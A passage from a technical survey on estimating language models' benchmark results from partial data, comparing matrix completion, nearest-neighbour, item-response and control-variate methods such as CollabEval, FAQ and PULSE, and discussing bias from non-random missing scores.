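Fisch and colleagues compared four ways of predicting a new model's answers to individual questions from the results of other models. The measure is again how much the predictions narrow the confidence interval when half of the new model's answers are known. Perfect predictions would narrow it by 29%.

| Table | Two-parameter model | Iterative SVD | Neural network | Nuclear norm |
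|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.7% | 10.6% | 15.0% | 9.5% |
| SWE-bench | 5.9% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| Translation | – | 12.9% | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| Attributed question answering | – | 17.3% | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| AlpacaEval | – | 11.5% | 9.5% | 5.9% |

Iterative SVD is the low-rank method from the earlier comparison of ranks, here with up to 16 components. AlpacaEval measures how well models follow instructions. The two-parameter model from item response theory applies only to right-or-wrong results, so it has just two entries.

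The neural network predicts a new model's result on a question from the other models' results on it. It can give each model a different weight, whereas a nearest-neighbour average weights the chosen models equally and ignores the rest. Learning these weights requires data, and on MMLU the network could learn from about 7,000 questions with the results of 102 other models. It did clearly better than the alternatives there, predicting about 55% of the variance in the new models' answers, compared with 40% for iterative SVD, by the formula used earlier to compare ranks. It had no advantage on the translation table, where it could learn from only 499 paragraphs, half of the data. Fisch and colleagues chose iterative SVD as their default because the network was less consistent when fewer answers were known.

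Poor fitting may explain the two-parameter model's bad result on MMLU, where it predicted only about 7% of the variance, less than a single component of the raw scores did. The choice of test models may also matter, since several of the six were small and old, such as Pythia-2.8B. If a weak model often guesses the same letter, its right answers depend on which letter is correct. Other weak models may share that habit, and a factor model or neural network can learn it from them, but a model with a single ability parameter can't represent it well. The result is therefore weak evidence against Rasch-type models in general, and especially against PromptEval's version, which compares templates for a single model.

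Predicting individual cells is unnecessary if only a model's overall score matters. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) estimates that score by regression from the answers to a small set of questions. Its simplest version chooses the questions at random and uses ridge regression, which keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. The approach competes directly with methods based on item response theory, but it doesn't fill in the individual answers.

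### A network trained on artificial tables

The methods so far learn only from the table they fill. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* presents MatrixFormer, a network trained instead on more than a million artificial tables with varied structures and patterns of missing cells. It reads a new table cell by cell, combines information within each row and then within each column, and repeats this eight times. For each missing cell, it produces a probability distribution and uses the mean as its prediction. Its 78 million parameters stay fixed, so it needs no training on the new table.

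The researchers tested it on four tables of benchmark scores. They removed a tenth of the models at a time, revealed up to 15 of each removed model's scores, and predicted the rest. They compared it with the linear predictor from *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which uses correlations between benchmarks. For instance, if two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 and a model scores two standard deviations above average on the first, the linear predictor gives it a score about 1.6 standard deviations above average on the second.

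With 15 benchmarks selected to be as informative as possible, the root mean squared errors, in standard deviations, were:

| Table | Models × columns | Cells known | MatrixFormer | Linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged collections | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Early BenchPress data | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| MTEB | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU by subject | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

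MTEB is a benchmark for models that produce text embeddings.

MatrixFormer did better than the linear predictor on the two sparse tables, about equally well on MTEB and worse on MMLU. This makes sense because the linear predictor depends on accurate correlations between benchmarks. With thousands of complete rows, it can estimate them precisely, and training on other tables adds little. In a sparse table, only a few models may have results on both benchmarks in a pair, which makes their correlation hard to estimate. On the BenchPress data, the linear predictor did little better than predicting each benchmark's average.

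One unusual score also affected the result for the merged table. In one of the ten test groups, a benchmark had only two scores from which to estimate its mean and standard deviation, and one of the removed models scored 15 standard deviations above that mean. Excluding this group removes more than half of MatrixFormer's advantage, leaving errors of 0.602 for MatrixFormer and 0.637 for the linear predictor. Root mean squared error is sensitive to such outliers, whereas the median errors used by Zeng and Papailiopoulos would hardly change.

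These tests included neither nearest neighbours nor the BenchPress method. MatrixFormer's error of 0.907 can't be compared with the 4.6 points, because the table called BenchPress is a different, smaller version of the one above and the errors are in other units. On 12 data tables unrelated to language models, MatrixFormer had the lowest error of these three methods at 1.017, followed by nearest neighbours at 1.202 and Soft-Impute at 1.266.

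### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests an extended Rasch model against nearest neighbours on the same cells. A related study, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), combines ideas from both approaches. It fits a latent space item response model to the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-bench Hard. This places models and questions on a map, and the log-odds of a right answer fall as the distance between model and question grows. The study examines whether a question's ten nearest neighbours have the same correct answer, such as "Yes", and whether the map improves predictions of held-out answers after accounting for the task and the correct answer. But its rows are models, and it uses neighbours to interpret the map, not to fill in missing results.

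The complete MMLU results from Polo and colleagues would be enough for a direct test, with a full table of templates and questions for each model and subject. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Select known cells by two-way balanced sampling, with the original budgets of 200 to 1,600 runs and with larger ones of 8,000 and 12,500. At 8,000 runs, two templates share about 26 questions, which gives row neighbours a reasonable chance.
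2. Fit the plain and extended Rasch models, a Rasch model with one added factor, and the row, column, two-sided and doubly robust neighbour methods to the same cells.
3. Use neighbours a second time on the residuals of the extended Rasch model, and add the average residual to the model's prediction.
4. Score all methods on the same hidden cells, with the overall average as the prediction wherever a method leaves a blank.

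The third step shows whether nearest-neighbour imputation can capture interactions that the Rasch model misses. In the second step, it must also estimate how hard the questions are, so it could do worse than the Rasch model even if it captures real interactions.

The scoring should cover both cells and templates, because accurate template averages can hide large errors in single cells. For cells, squared error is safer than log-loss. If three neighbours all have right answers, their average predicts a right answer with probability 1, and the log-loss is infinite if the cell's actual answer is wrong. For templates, the evaluator could report the error in each template's accuracy, the error in the sorted distribution of accuracies, and how far the template chosen as best falls short of the true best.

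A second version could allow every method to use the other 14 models' complete results. Each question would then have 1,400 results from other models, enough to find similar questions even if the new model had only 200 runs. Among the 25 questions most similar to the target, the new model would have about 20 runs across all templates, which a two-sided method could average. The extended Rasch model should also use this information, for example by including each question's average among the other models as a covariate. Otherwise, nearest-neighbour imputation could do better because of the extra data rather than the method.

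With up to 1,600 runs and no data from other models, the extended Rasch model should fill in missing results best because the templates share so few questions. The outcome at 8,000 runs is harder to predict. If the residual neighbours reduce the error there, templates and questions must interact in a pattern that similar rows or columns share. The same templates and questions recur for every model, so the 855 tables are not independent tests of this. It is better to average the difference between methods within each model and check whether it is consistent across the 15 models.

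## What happens when the missing cells are not a random sample?

Most proofs about matrix completion assume that the known cells are chosen at random. But evaluators often choose which cells to run for a reason, and statisticians distinguish three cases by what that reason depends on.

Cells are missing completely at random if each has the same chance of being run, regardless of the results. An evaluator who picks 200 cells uniformly at random produces this pattern. PromptEval's balanced sampling comes close because its choice of cells doesn't depend on the answers, although it does even out the number of runs per template and question.

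Cells are confusingly called "missing at random" if the choice of which cells to run depends only on results already recorded. For example, a prompt search may drop a template if its first scores are poor, and an adaptive test may follow a right answer with a harder question. The definition Chin and colleagues use also requires every cell to have some chance of being run.

Cells are missing not at random if whether a score is reported depends on something outside the recorded data, such as the score itself. For example, a developer might publish scores only for benchmarks on which its model does well. Public tables are at risk of this. In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected, about four in five scores come from developers' own materials, and popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented.

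### Choices based on earlier results

Simple averages can be badly biased when the evaluator uses earlier results to choose what to run next. Suppose every template has a true accuracy of 50%. The evaluator asks one question with each template, stops if the answer is wrong and asks nine more if it is right. Half of the templates score 0%, and the others average 55%. The mean of the templates' scores is 27.5%, although half of all the recorded answers are right.

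The Rasch likelihood needs no correction for this stopping rule. The probability of the whole record is

$$\prod_{\text{known}}P(Y_{ij}\mid\theta_i,\beta_j)\;\times\;\prod_{t}P(\text{choice}_t\mid\text{results before }t),$$

and the second product does not contain θ or β, so the same effects maximise the likelihood with or without it. As before, though, a template with only wrong answers has no finite effect without covariates or a penalty.

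Row-neighbour imputation also has a guarantee when earlier results influence which cells are run, but it requires every cell to keep some chance of being run. A prompt search that permanently drops templates breaks this condition. If it drops the worse half of 100 templates after 20 questions, only the remaining 50 have results on question 21, and they all did at least as well as the dropped templates on the first 20. Copying their results will probably overestimate how well a dropped template would have done. If the search occasionally ran dropped templates too, their results would provide better matches for other dropped templates.

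### Choices based on hidden abilities

Suppose strong models have an ability of 1 and take only hard questions, with a difficulty of 1, while weak models have an ability of −1 and take only easy questions, with a difficulty of −1. Every known cell then has a 50% chance of a right answer. Some versions of item response theory assume that all models' abilities come from one distribution, whichever questions the models took. Such a version would estimate that all the models are equally good and all the questions equally hard, so it would predict 50% for strong models on easy questions, where the true figure is 88%.

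A Rasch model with a separate effect for each row avoids this error because it assumes nothing about how abilities are distributed. If the additive model is correct and some observed cells link the two groups, the comparison is not biased when strong language models take mostly hard questions.

If the additive model is not correct, its predictions can be biased when the choice of scores to publish depends on variation it leaves out. Suppose a language model scores 70% on half of a set of equally hard benchmarks and 50% on the other half, and its developer publishes only the better half. The additive model will predict 70% for every missing benchmark, which is 20 points too high.

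Spectral methods, which work from a table's components, can fail even without such interactions. USVT, for example, puts a zero in each missing cell, keeps the large components and divides by the fraction of cells known. In a half-full table, a cell with a true value of 0.6 and a 50% chance of being known has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.6 before USVT removes the small components. With a 90% chance, the expected value is 1.08, and with a 10% chance it is 0.12. Corrected versions estimate each cell's chance of being known and weight the known cells by the inverse of that chance. A known cell that had a 10% chance then gets a weight of 10, which adds noise, and weighting cannot correct for cells that had no chance of being known.

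### Why matching on one cell tolerates uneven coverage

A neighbour estimate uses rows that have a result in the target column, and its error depends on how closely those rows match the target row. It doesn't divide by the probability that those cells were run, so that probability matters only indirectly, if uneven coverage removes the good matches or leaves the rows overlapping only on questions that do little to predict the missing result.

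Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, develop this idea into a method that needs no single close match:

1. Find a set of rows with results in the target column, and a set of columns in which the target row and all those rows have results.
2. Remove the small components from this complete block, to reduce noise.
3. Find the weighted combination of the rows that best reproduces the target row's known results.
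4. Apply the same weights to the rows' results in the target column.

Suppose model A has values of 2, 0 and 1 on three benchmarks, and model B has 0, 2 and 3. The target model has 1 and 2 on the first two. Adding half of A's values to B's reproduces both of these, so the estimate for the third benchmark is 0.5 × 1 + 3 = 3.5. Neither A nor B resembles the target, and no average of their values on the third benchmark could exceed 3.

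The proof holds however the pattern of known cells depends on the hidden factors, even if some cells have no chance of being known. It requires the target row's factors to be a combination of the chosen rows' factors, and the target column's factors to be a combination of the chosen columns' factors. The column condition fails in the earlier example, where the known results are all on algebra and the missing one is on history.

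Agarwal and colleagues compared their new method with corrected versions of USVT and Soft-Impute on simulated tables without noise. When 35% of the cells were chosen at random, Soft-Impute and the new method were both much more accurate than USVT. When simulated users mostly rated films they loved or hated, only the new method stayed accurate. The new method also had the lowest average error when users rated a common core of films plus their favourite genres, though its results varied more between trials. Tables of right and wrong answers are far noisier than these simulated tables.

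This robustness requires more data. If all targets can share one set of rows and columns, the method needs about $r/\delta^2$ times as many cells as standard completion does when the observed cells are chosen at random, where r is the number of factors and δ is the error. With two factors and an error of 0.1, that is 200 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the bound holds for each cell, not only on average.

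The table below summarises the guarantees. A dash means that the sources give none, which does not prove that the method fails.

| Method | Lottery | Earlier results | Hidden factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row neighbours | yes | yes, if every cell has a chance | – |
| Two-sided neighbours | yes | – | yes, with enough neighbours |
| Doubly robust neighbours | yes | – | – |
| Synthetic neighbours | yes | – | yes, with suitable rows and columns |
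| USVT and Soft-Impute | yes | – | – |
| Rasch with separate effects | yes | likelihood unchanged | yes, if additive and well linked |

Sadhukhan and colleagues show that two-sided nearest-neighbour imputation keeps its optimal error rate when the missing cells are not a random sample. Among the methods that match whole distributions, the kernel version has a guarantee when hidden factors influence which cells are missing, but the Wasserstein version has one only when cells are missing purely by chance.

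None of these guarantees holds if a developer looks at the results and then withholds the bad ones. If a language model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and its developer deletes half of the wrong answers, the remaining record has 60 right answers out of 80, or 75%. The deletion doubles the odds of a right answer in every known cell, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds. A Rasch model will therefore fit the record perfectly, but with a row effect 0.69 too high, and nothing in the table will distinguish the language model from one that is really better.

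### Evidence from other fields

Chin and colleagues' benchmark includes three tables from outside AI whose missing cells are not a random sample. In the step-count data, the gaps depend partly on when participants were available. In the film ratings, popular films and active users are over-represented. The third table holds cigarette sales in 39 US states. Its missing cells are the sales California would have had from 1989 on without its 1988 tobacco law, which could not be observed because the law was in force.

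They conclude that USVT and Soft-Impute often get worse under such patterns while neighbour methods remain competitive. The results support this for USVT, but Soft-Impute did about as well as ordinary neighbours on step counts and film ratings, even though it has no guarantee there. On cigarette sales, row neighbours had lower errors than the standard economic method for this problem, which builds a weighted combination of other states and also uses data such as income and prices. Column neighbours did worse than the other neighbour methods.

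These results are weak evidence about language models, because Chin and colleagues hid cells only at random in the language-model task. The test cells for step counts and film ratings came from the known part of each table, so the errors on the cells that were really missing could be larger.

### New and stronger models

A new model that is stronger than all the others is the hardest case for row neighbours. If no earlier model has answered a question correctly, every row gives the prediction that the new model will also get it wrong. A plain average of other models' scores also can't exceed the highest of those scores.

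In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods of estimating a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with complete results from at least 84 models. In one experiment, they fitted the methods to a random 75% of the models and tested them on the rest. In the other, they fitted the methods to the lowest-scoring half of the models and tested them on the highest-scoring 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

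| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Regression that selects its own questions (lasso) | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Questions and regression optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
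| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Representative questions, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Representative questions with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory plus representative questions | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Predictions corrected by their average error | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Nearly every method beat the plain average for similar models, but only the last method did for stronger models. It did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though its advantage almost disappeared with 200 questions. With 50 questions, regression and low-rank completion had about three times the plain average's error. Increasing the number of questions to 200 reduced regression's error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, so most of that error was systematic.

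Item response theory degraded much less, probably because it estimates the new model's ability from the model's own answers and its curve extends beyond the abilities seen before. The regressions captured only how weak models' answers relate to weak models' totals. The weighted version of representative questions also degraded little. It resembles column neighbours, because each tested question represents a cluster of similar ones and the new model's own answers determine the level of the estimate. The study did not include row neighbours.

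Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each new model agreed with the earlier ones on individual questions, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Almost every method except the plain average tended to have larger errors for models that agreed less. For similar models, regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50 questions and the plain average had 3.3 with 100, which does not match the paper's claim that the plain average beats every method if it gets twice as many questions.

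Zeng and Papailiopoulos obtained more encouraging results for whole benchmark scores. For each of 27 models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, they revealed one, five or ten scores chosen at random and predicted the others from these and the scores of models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

These figures include the revealed scores as predictions with zero error, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so revealing ten leaves 11 to predict. The median of ten zeros and 11 real errors is the smallest real error, and the reported figure is 0.5 points. The effect is milder when five scores are revealed. For a model with 34 scores, the reported median then falls at about the 43rd percentile of the real errors.

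The 27 models were also new, but not necessarily stronger than earlier ones. They include GPT-4.1 nano, a small model for which the median prediction error was 4.8 points with five scores and 5.4 with ten. Many of the others had peers of similar ability in the table. In separate tests, the error rose when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models most similar to the target. They also predicted the newest third of the models better from the middle third than from the oldest. For a model stronger than all its predecessors, they recommend summarising models by a few capability measures and extrapolating from those instead.

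A new model may not have been tested on any of the same questions as older ones. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares models through embeddings of their answers, which works without shared questions. A model that outperforms all the others would still have no close match.

### Testing with realistic gaps

Hiding known cells at random tests a method mostly on well-covered parts of the table. Suppose 60 of 84 models have a score on benchmark X and 8 have a score on benchmark Y. If the method's average error is 3 points on X and 8 on Y, random hiding gives an average error of 3.6 points, because most of the test cells come from X. But most of the missing cells are in Y (76, compared with 24 in X), so the average error on the missing cells is 6.8 points.

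A better test copies the real pattern of gaps. For a new model with only a few results, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose an earlier model with a nearly complete row, preferably one that was the strongest at its release.
2. Remove all models released later, and any close relatives that the new model would not have.
3. Hide the cells that are missing for the new model, and predict them.
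4. Repeat this with other earlier models, and compare the errors with those from hiding the same number of cells at random.

When a prompt search leaves cells empty, the evaluator can rerun it on a complete table, such as Polo and colleagues' MMLU results, and score the predictions for the cells the search skipped. Zhang and colleagues' split between weak and strong models is the same kind of test.

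Tests that hide known scores and predict them can't detect selective publication, because the withheld scores are not in the table. Independent leaderboards sometimes report scores that a developer left out. If those scores are consistently lower than predicted, they were probably not missing at random, although differences in test settings could have the same effect. Running the benchmarks for a random sample of the missing cells gives a clearer answer.

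## Can imputed results be used without trusting the low-rank assumption?

Imputed results can improve the estimate of a model's average score even if the low-rank assumption is wrong, as long as the evaluator tests the model on randomly chosen questions. The tested questions give an unbiased estimate on their own, and the imputed values only reduce its random error. If the table isn't low rank, the evaluator gains less precision, but the estimate stays unbiased.

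### Correcting for an easy or hard sample

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a new model gets 62% right on 100 of them chosen at random. A matrix completion algorithm also predicts the model's result on every question. The predictions average 58% on the 100 tested questions and 53% on all 1,000. The sample therefore seems 5 points easier than the whole benchmark, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 5 = 57%.

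Used this way, the predictions are a control variate. Fisch and colleagues build CollabEval on this idea. If a model has answered a set $\mathcal J_i$ of n questions out of N, with results $Y_{ij}$ and predictions $\hat Y_{ij}$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i=\frac1n\sum_{j\in\mathcal J_i}Y_{ij}-\lambda_i\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j\in\mathcal J_i}\hat Y_{ij}-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat Y_{ij}\Big).$$

The term in brackets averages zero over many random samples, whatever the predictions are. If every prediction in the example were 10 points higher, the two averages would be 68% and 63%, and the estimate would still be 57%. Simply filling the 900 untested cells with predictions would give 53.4% with the original predictions and 62.4% with the higher ones.

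The weight λ, which was 1 in the example, determines how much the predictions count. Its best value is the covariance between predictions and results divided by the variance of the predictions. If predictions and results are unrelated, this value is zero and the estimate is the plain average of the results on the tested questions. Survey statisticians have used such estimators since the 1970s. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the version with λ = 1 as the difference estimator and the version with an estimated λ as the generalised regression estimator.

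### Why the algorithm must not see the answers it predicts

Many completion algorithms, including the iterative SVD in CollabEval, leave known cells unchanged. If the evaluator used such a completed table directly, the prediction for each tested question would equal its recorded result. With λ = 1, the first two averages in the formula would then cancel, leaving only the uncorrected average of the filled table.

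CollabEval avoids this by cross-fitting:

1. Split the tested questions at random into ten groups.
2. Hide the new models' results on one group, complete the table from everything else, and keep the predictions for the hidden results.
3. Repeat this for the other nine groups.
4. For each untested question, average the ten predictions.

The older models' results are never hidden. Fisch and colleagues prove that the confidence intervals are valid for large samples if the algorithm is stable, meaning that its predictions settle on a fixed function of the older models' results as the data grow. This holds even if that function predicts poorly. The proof doesn't require a low-rank table, so a stable nearest-neighbour method could make the predictions instead.

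### How much precision the correction adds

Let ρ be the correlation between predictions and results, and σ² the variance of the results. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate in a large sample is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1-\rho^2\Big(1-\frac nN\Big)\Big].$$

For a correlation of 0.6 and a tenth of the questions tested, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.676. The width of the interval is proportional to the square root of this factor, which is 0.82, so the interval is 18% narrower.

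This formula is for accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark samples. Even perfect predictions leave some error, because the N questions are only a sample of that population. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the correction multiplies the plain average's variance by 1 − ρ², whatever share of the questions the evaluator tests. The table shows how much narrower the interval becomes in each case.

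| Correlation | Wider population, 10% tested | Wider population, 50% tested | This benchmark only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 18% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 23% | 56% |

With very few tested questions, errors in λ can cancel the gain. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed data and a very large pool of untested cases, the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.58 for 5 tested questions, 0.21 for 25 and 0.10 for 100. According to their formula, at a correlation of 0.6 the correction reduces variance by 2% with 5 questions and 29% with 20, compared with 36% in a large sample.

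Intervals can also be too narrow in small samples, because the usual variance formula ignores the error in estimating λ. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labelled cases and a correlation of 0.81, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the plain average. Estimating λ on one half of the cases and applying it to the other half largely fixed this. CollabEval cross-fits the predictions but estimates λ from the same results that it averages, so its intervals may also be too narrow in small samples.

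### Results on five datasets

Fisch and colleagues tested CollabEval on the five tables used earlier to compare ranks and imputation methods. They resampled the questions 10,000 times, revealed some of the new models' results, and checked how often a 90% interval contained the true average. Coverage was close to 90%, even with less than a fifth of the results revealed. With half revealed, it ranged from 88.1% to 91.6% across the tables and numbers of cross-fitting groups.

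The intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than those of the plain average when few results were known, and more than 30% narrower for attributed question answering. CollabEval needed about 45% of the results to match the precision of a plain average with 60%. This saves a quarter of the runs and, by the variance formula, implies a correlation of about 0.67.

Plain imputation, which treats the predictions as results, did not keep its coverage, and its error was sometimes larger than the plain average's. Fisch and colleagues also tried a simpler control variate, the older models' average score on each question. It reduced the error less than matrix completion did, which suggests that the completed table contains useful information beyond each question's difficulty.

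The choice of older models affected precision but not coverage. Randomly chosen older models gave the narrowest intervals and the lowest-scoring ones the widest, though even these improved on the plain average. The correction turns a systematic error into a loss of precision. This explains why, in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, only the corrected predictions beat the plain average on stronger models.

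Two new models are best compared on the same questions, because an easy sample then raises both scores and its effect mostly cancels in the difference. With this design, CollabEval's intervals for the difference were over 30% narrower at small samples than those of a baseline that tested each model on its own random questions, so part of the gain comes from the pairing alone. The same design can compare two prompt templates.

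### Random does not have to mean uniform

An evaluator can test informative questions more often, as long as every question has a known chance of being chosen. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, do this for one new model at a time. Their method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), chooses question j with probability $q_j$ at each step and computes

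$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\hat p_k+\frac{Y_j-\hat p_j}{N\,q_j},$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the predicted chance of a right answer to question k. The final estimate averages these values over all steps. A question that is twice as likely to be chosen counts half as much when it is, so the estimate stays unbiased.

If the true probabilities were known, the best $q_j$ would be proportional to $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$. The evaluator would then choose a question with a 50% chance of a right answer 3.6 times as often as one with a 98% chance. Early on, FAQ also favours the questions most informative about the new model's factors. By default, it makes 5% of its choices uniformly at random, so that no question's chance of being chosen gets too close to zero.

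Wu and colleagues took results for 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, used the older half as history and tested FAQ on the newer half. With a complete history, uniform sampling needed four to five times as many questions to match FAQ's precision. Coverage stayed within one percentage point of the intended 95% and was no worse for newer or more accurate models. With only 0.1% of the history known, FAQ's advantage over uniform sampling was small.

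The factor of four to five probably overstates the gain. Wu and colleagues' formula for their uniform baseline divides the number of right answers by the planned number of questions, but the actual number varies at random, which adds noise that an ordinary average doesn't have. Compared with the strongest baseline, using FAQ was equivalent to having 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions. CollabEval's saving in runs looks smaller partly because its intervals are for the wider population of questions. If only the benchmark at hand mattered, a correlation of 0.67 would be equivalent to having about 1.8 times as many questions.

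These guarantees hold only for large samples. Wu and colleagues calculate that one standard method that guarantees 95% coverage for any sample size would give an interval of ±157 percentage points after 1,200 questions, wider than the range of possible scores.

### Why relying on the model saves more

PromptEval can use less than 1% of the cells because it does not check each template's predictions against a separate random sample. For a template with 60% accuracy and two runs, even a perfectly tuned correction with a correlation of 0.6 only reduces the standard error from 35 percentage points to 28.

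To reduce the standard error to 2.5 points on a subject with 250 questions, an evaluator would need to test each template on about 151 questions without the correction, or 124 with it. Even with the correction, testing 100 templates would mean running about half of the table. But to estimate the average over all templates, the evaluator can pool the 200 runs in the correction, which gives a standard error of about 2.8 points. The evaluator then needs to rely on the extended Rasch model only for the spread between templates.

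Uncorrected predictions can still be more accurate when there are few runs. If their only error is a bias of 3 points, they beat a corrected estimate with a correlation of 0.6 until the evaluator has tested about 170 questions. But the evaluator doesn't know the bias, and measuring it to within a point or two takes hundreds of runs.

Predictions of whole benchmark scores are even harder to check. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a few known scores for a new model improve the predictions more than adding results from more older models does. Scores on five randomly chosen benchmarks could roughly correct the new model's predicted average over all the benchmarks, but not its predicted score on a particular benchmark.

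### Finding the best model or template

When only the best row matters, evaluators can save more by spending few runs on poor rows. A bandit algorithm does this by repeatedly choosing which row to test next from the results so far. Zhou and colleagues adapted one called UCB-E. It gives each row a score of

$$\bar Y_i+\sqrt{a/n_i},$$

where $\bar Y_i$ is the row's average, $n_i$ is its number of runs and a controls the size of the bonus for uncertainty. With a = 1, a template gets a bonus of 20 points after 25 runs and 10 points after 100. The algorithm tests the row with the highest score on a random new question, then updates the score.

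Their second algorithm, UCB-E-LRF, adds low-rank factorisation:

1. Run 5% of the cells at random.
2. Fit 64 rank-1 models to the results, each with some known cells left out at random.
3. Fill each row with the average predictions, and add a bonus that grows with the disagreement between the 64 models.
4. Take the row with the highest total, run the 32 questions on which the models disagree most, and refit.

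On the AlpacaEval table without GPT-4 Turbo, which was the clear winner, both algorithms reliably found a top model after running 8% of the cells, while random testing needed 80% to 90%. The hardest case, the 205 templates for school mathematics, needed more than 20% for perfect reliability, which is above the overall figure of 5% to 15%. Factorisation saved about 10% of the cells compared with UCB-E on the two tables of templates, but UCB-E was slightly better on easier tables. Rank 1 worked better than ranks 2 and 5, probably because there were too few results to fit more factors.

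UCB-E-LRF treats predictions as results, so a systematic error can favour the wrong row. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, add the correction to UCB-E and call the result PULSE. Each time PULSE selects a model, it tests a random question j from the set U of questions that the model has not yet answered, and computes

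$$\frac1N\Big[\sum_{k\notin U}Y_{ik}+\lambda\sum_{k\in U}\hat Y_{ik}+|U|\,(Y_{ij}-\lambda\hat Y_{ij})\Big].$$

PULSE fixes λ and the predictions before it collects the new answer, which keeps the estimate unbiased even though earlier results determine which model it tests. A single estimate is very noisy. In the example with 1,000 questions, if λ is 1 and the model has a predicted 50% chance of answering the next question correctly, a right answer gives an estimate of 98% and a wrong one gives 8%. PULSE therefore averages the estimates from all of a model's steps and, in practice, tests 64 questions per step.

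Tolochinsky and colleagues used the same leaderboard data as Wu and colleagues. They learned the question factors from older models, kept them fixed, and searched for the best of 1,000 newer models. The best model led the second best by 1, 2 or 3 points. To find the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E. A version that filled in predictions without correcting them did worst at every budget.

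UCB-E-LRF succeeds despite also using uncorrected predictions, mostly because it chooses uncertain questions. When Zhou and colleagues kept the imputed averages but chose the questions at random, performance on the mathematics templates was much worse. Because UCB-E-LRF doesn't choose questions at random, the correction can't be added to it as it stands. An evaluator could instead give uncertain questions a higher but known probability of being chosen, as FAQ does. Tolochinsky and colleagues suggest this as an extension of PULSE.

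PULSE also has a theorem that gives a lower bound on its chance of success. To get this lower bound, the theorem bounds the chance of a large error for each model at each possible number of steps, and subtracts the sum of these bounds from 1. With a = 1, the value used in the experiments, the error bound for a single model's first step is at least 1.72, so the guaranteed chance of success is below zero. The evidence that PULSE finds the best model comes from the experiments.

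Averaging all the steps also keeps the noisy early estimates in a model's average, even after the model has answered every question. With a correlation of 0.6, this leaves a standard error of about 0.2 points on a benchmark of 12,000 questions and 1.4 points on one of 250. The evaluator should switch to the exact average once all the answers are in.

### What the correction does not protect

The correction applies to averages and to differences between averages. An average can be right while every cell is wrong, so an evaluator who wants to choose a template for each question still needs a model that predicts individual cells well. The correction is also unreliable for groups with few tested questions. Three algebra questions, for example, are too few to reliably correct a predicted algebra score.

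Quantiles across templates can also be wrong, because random errors still spread the corrected estimates too far apart. Each CollabEval interval has 90% coverage on its own, so about ten out of 100 will miss the true value. Fisch and colleagues mention a standard adjustment that makes the intervals cover all models at once, but for 100 models it doubles their width.

Only the new model's questions need to be chosen at random. Older models' results can have gaps for any reason, including selective publication, because these results affect only how accurate the predictions are. But the correction is unreliable if a developer has chosen which of the new model's scores to publish.
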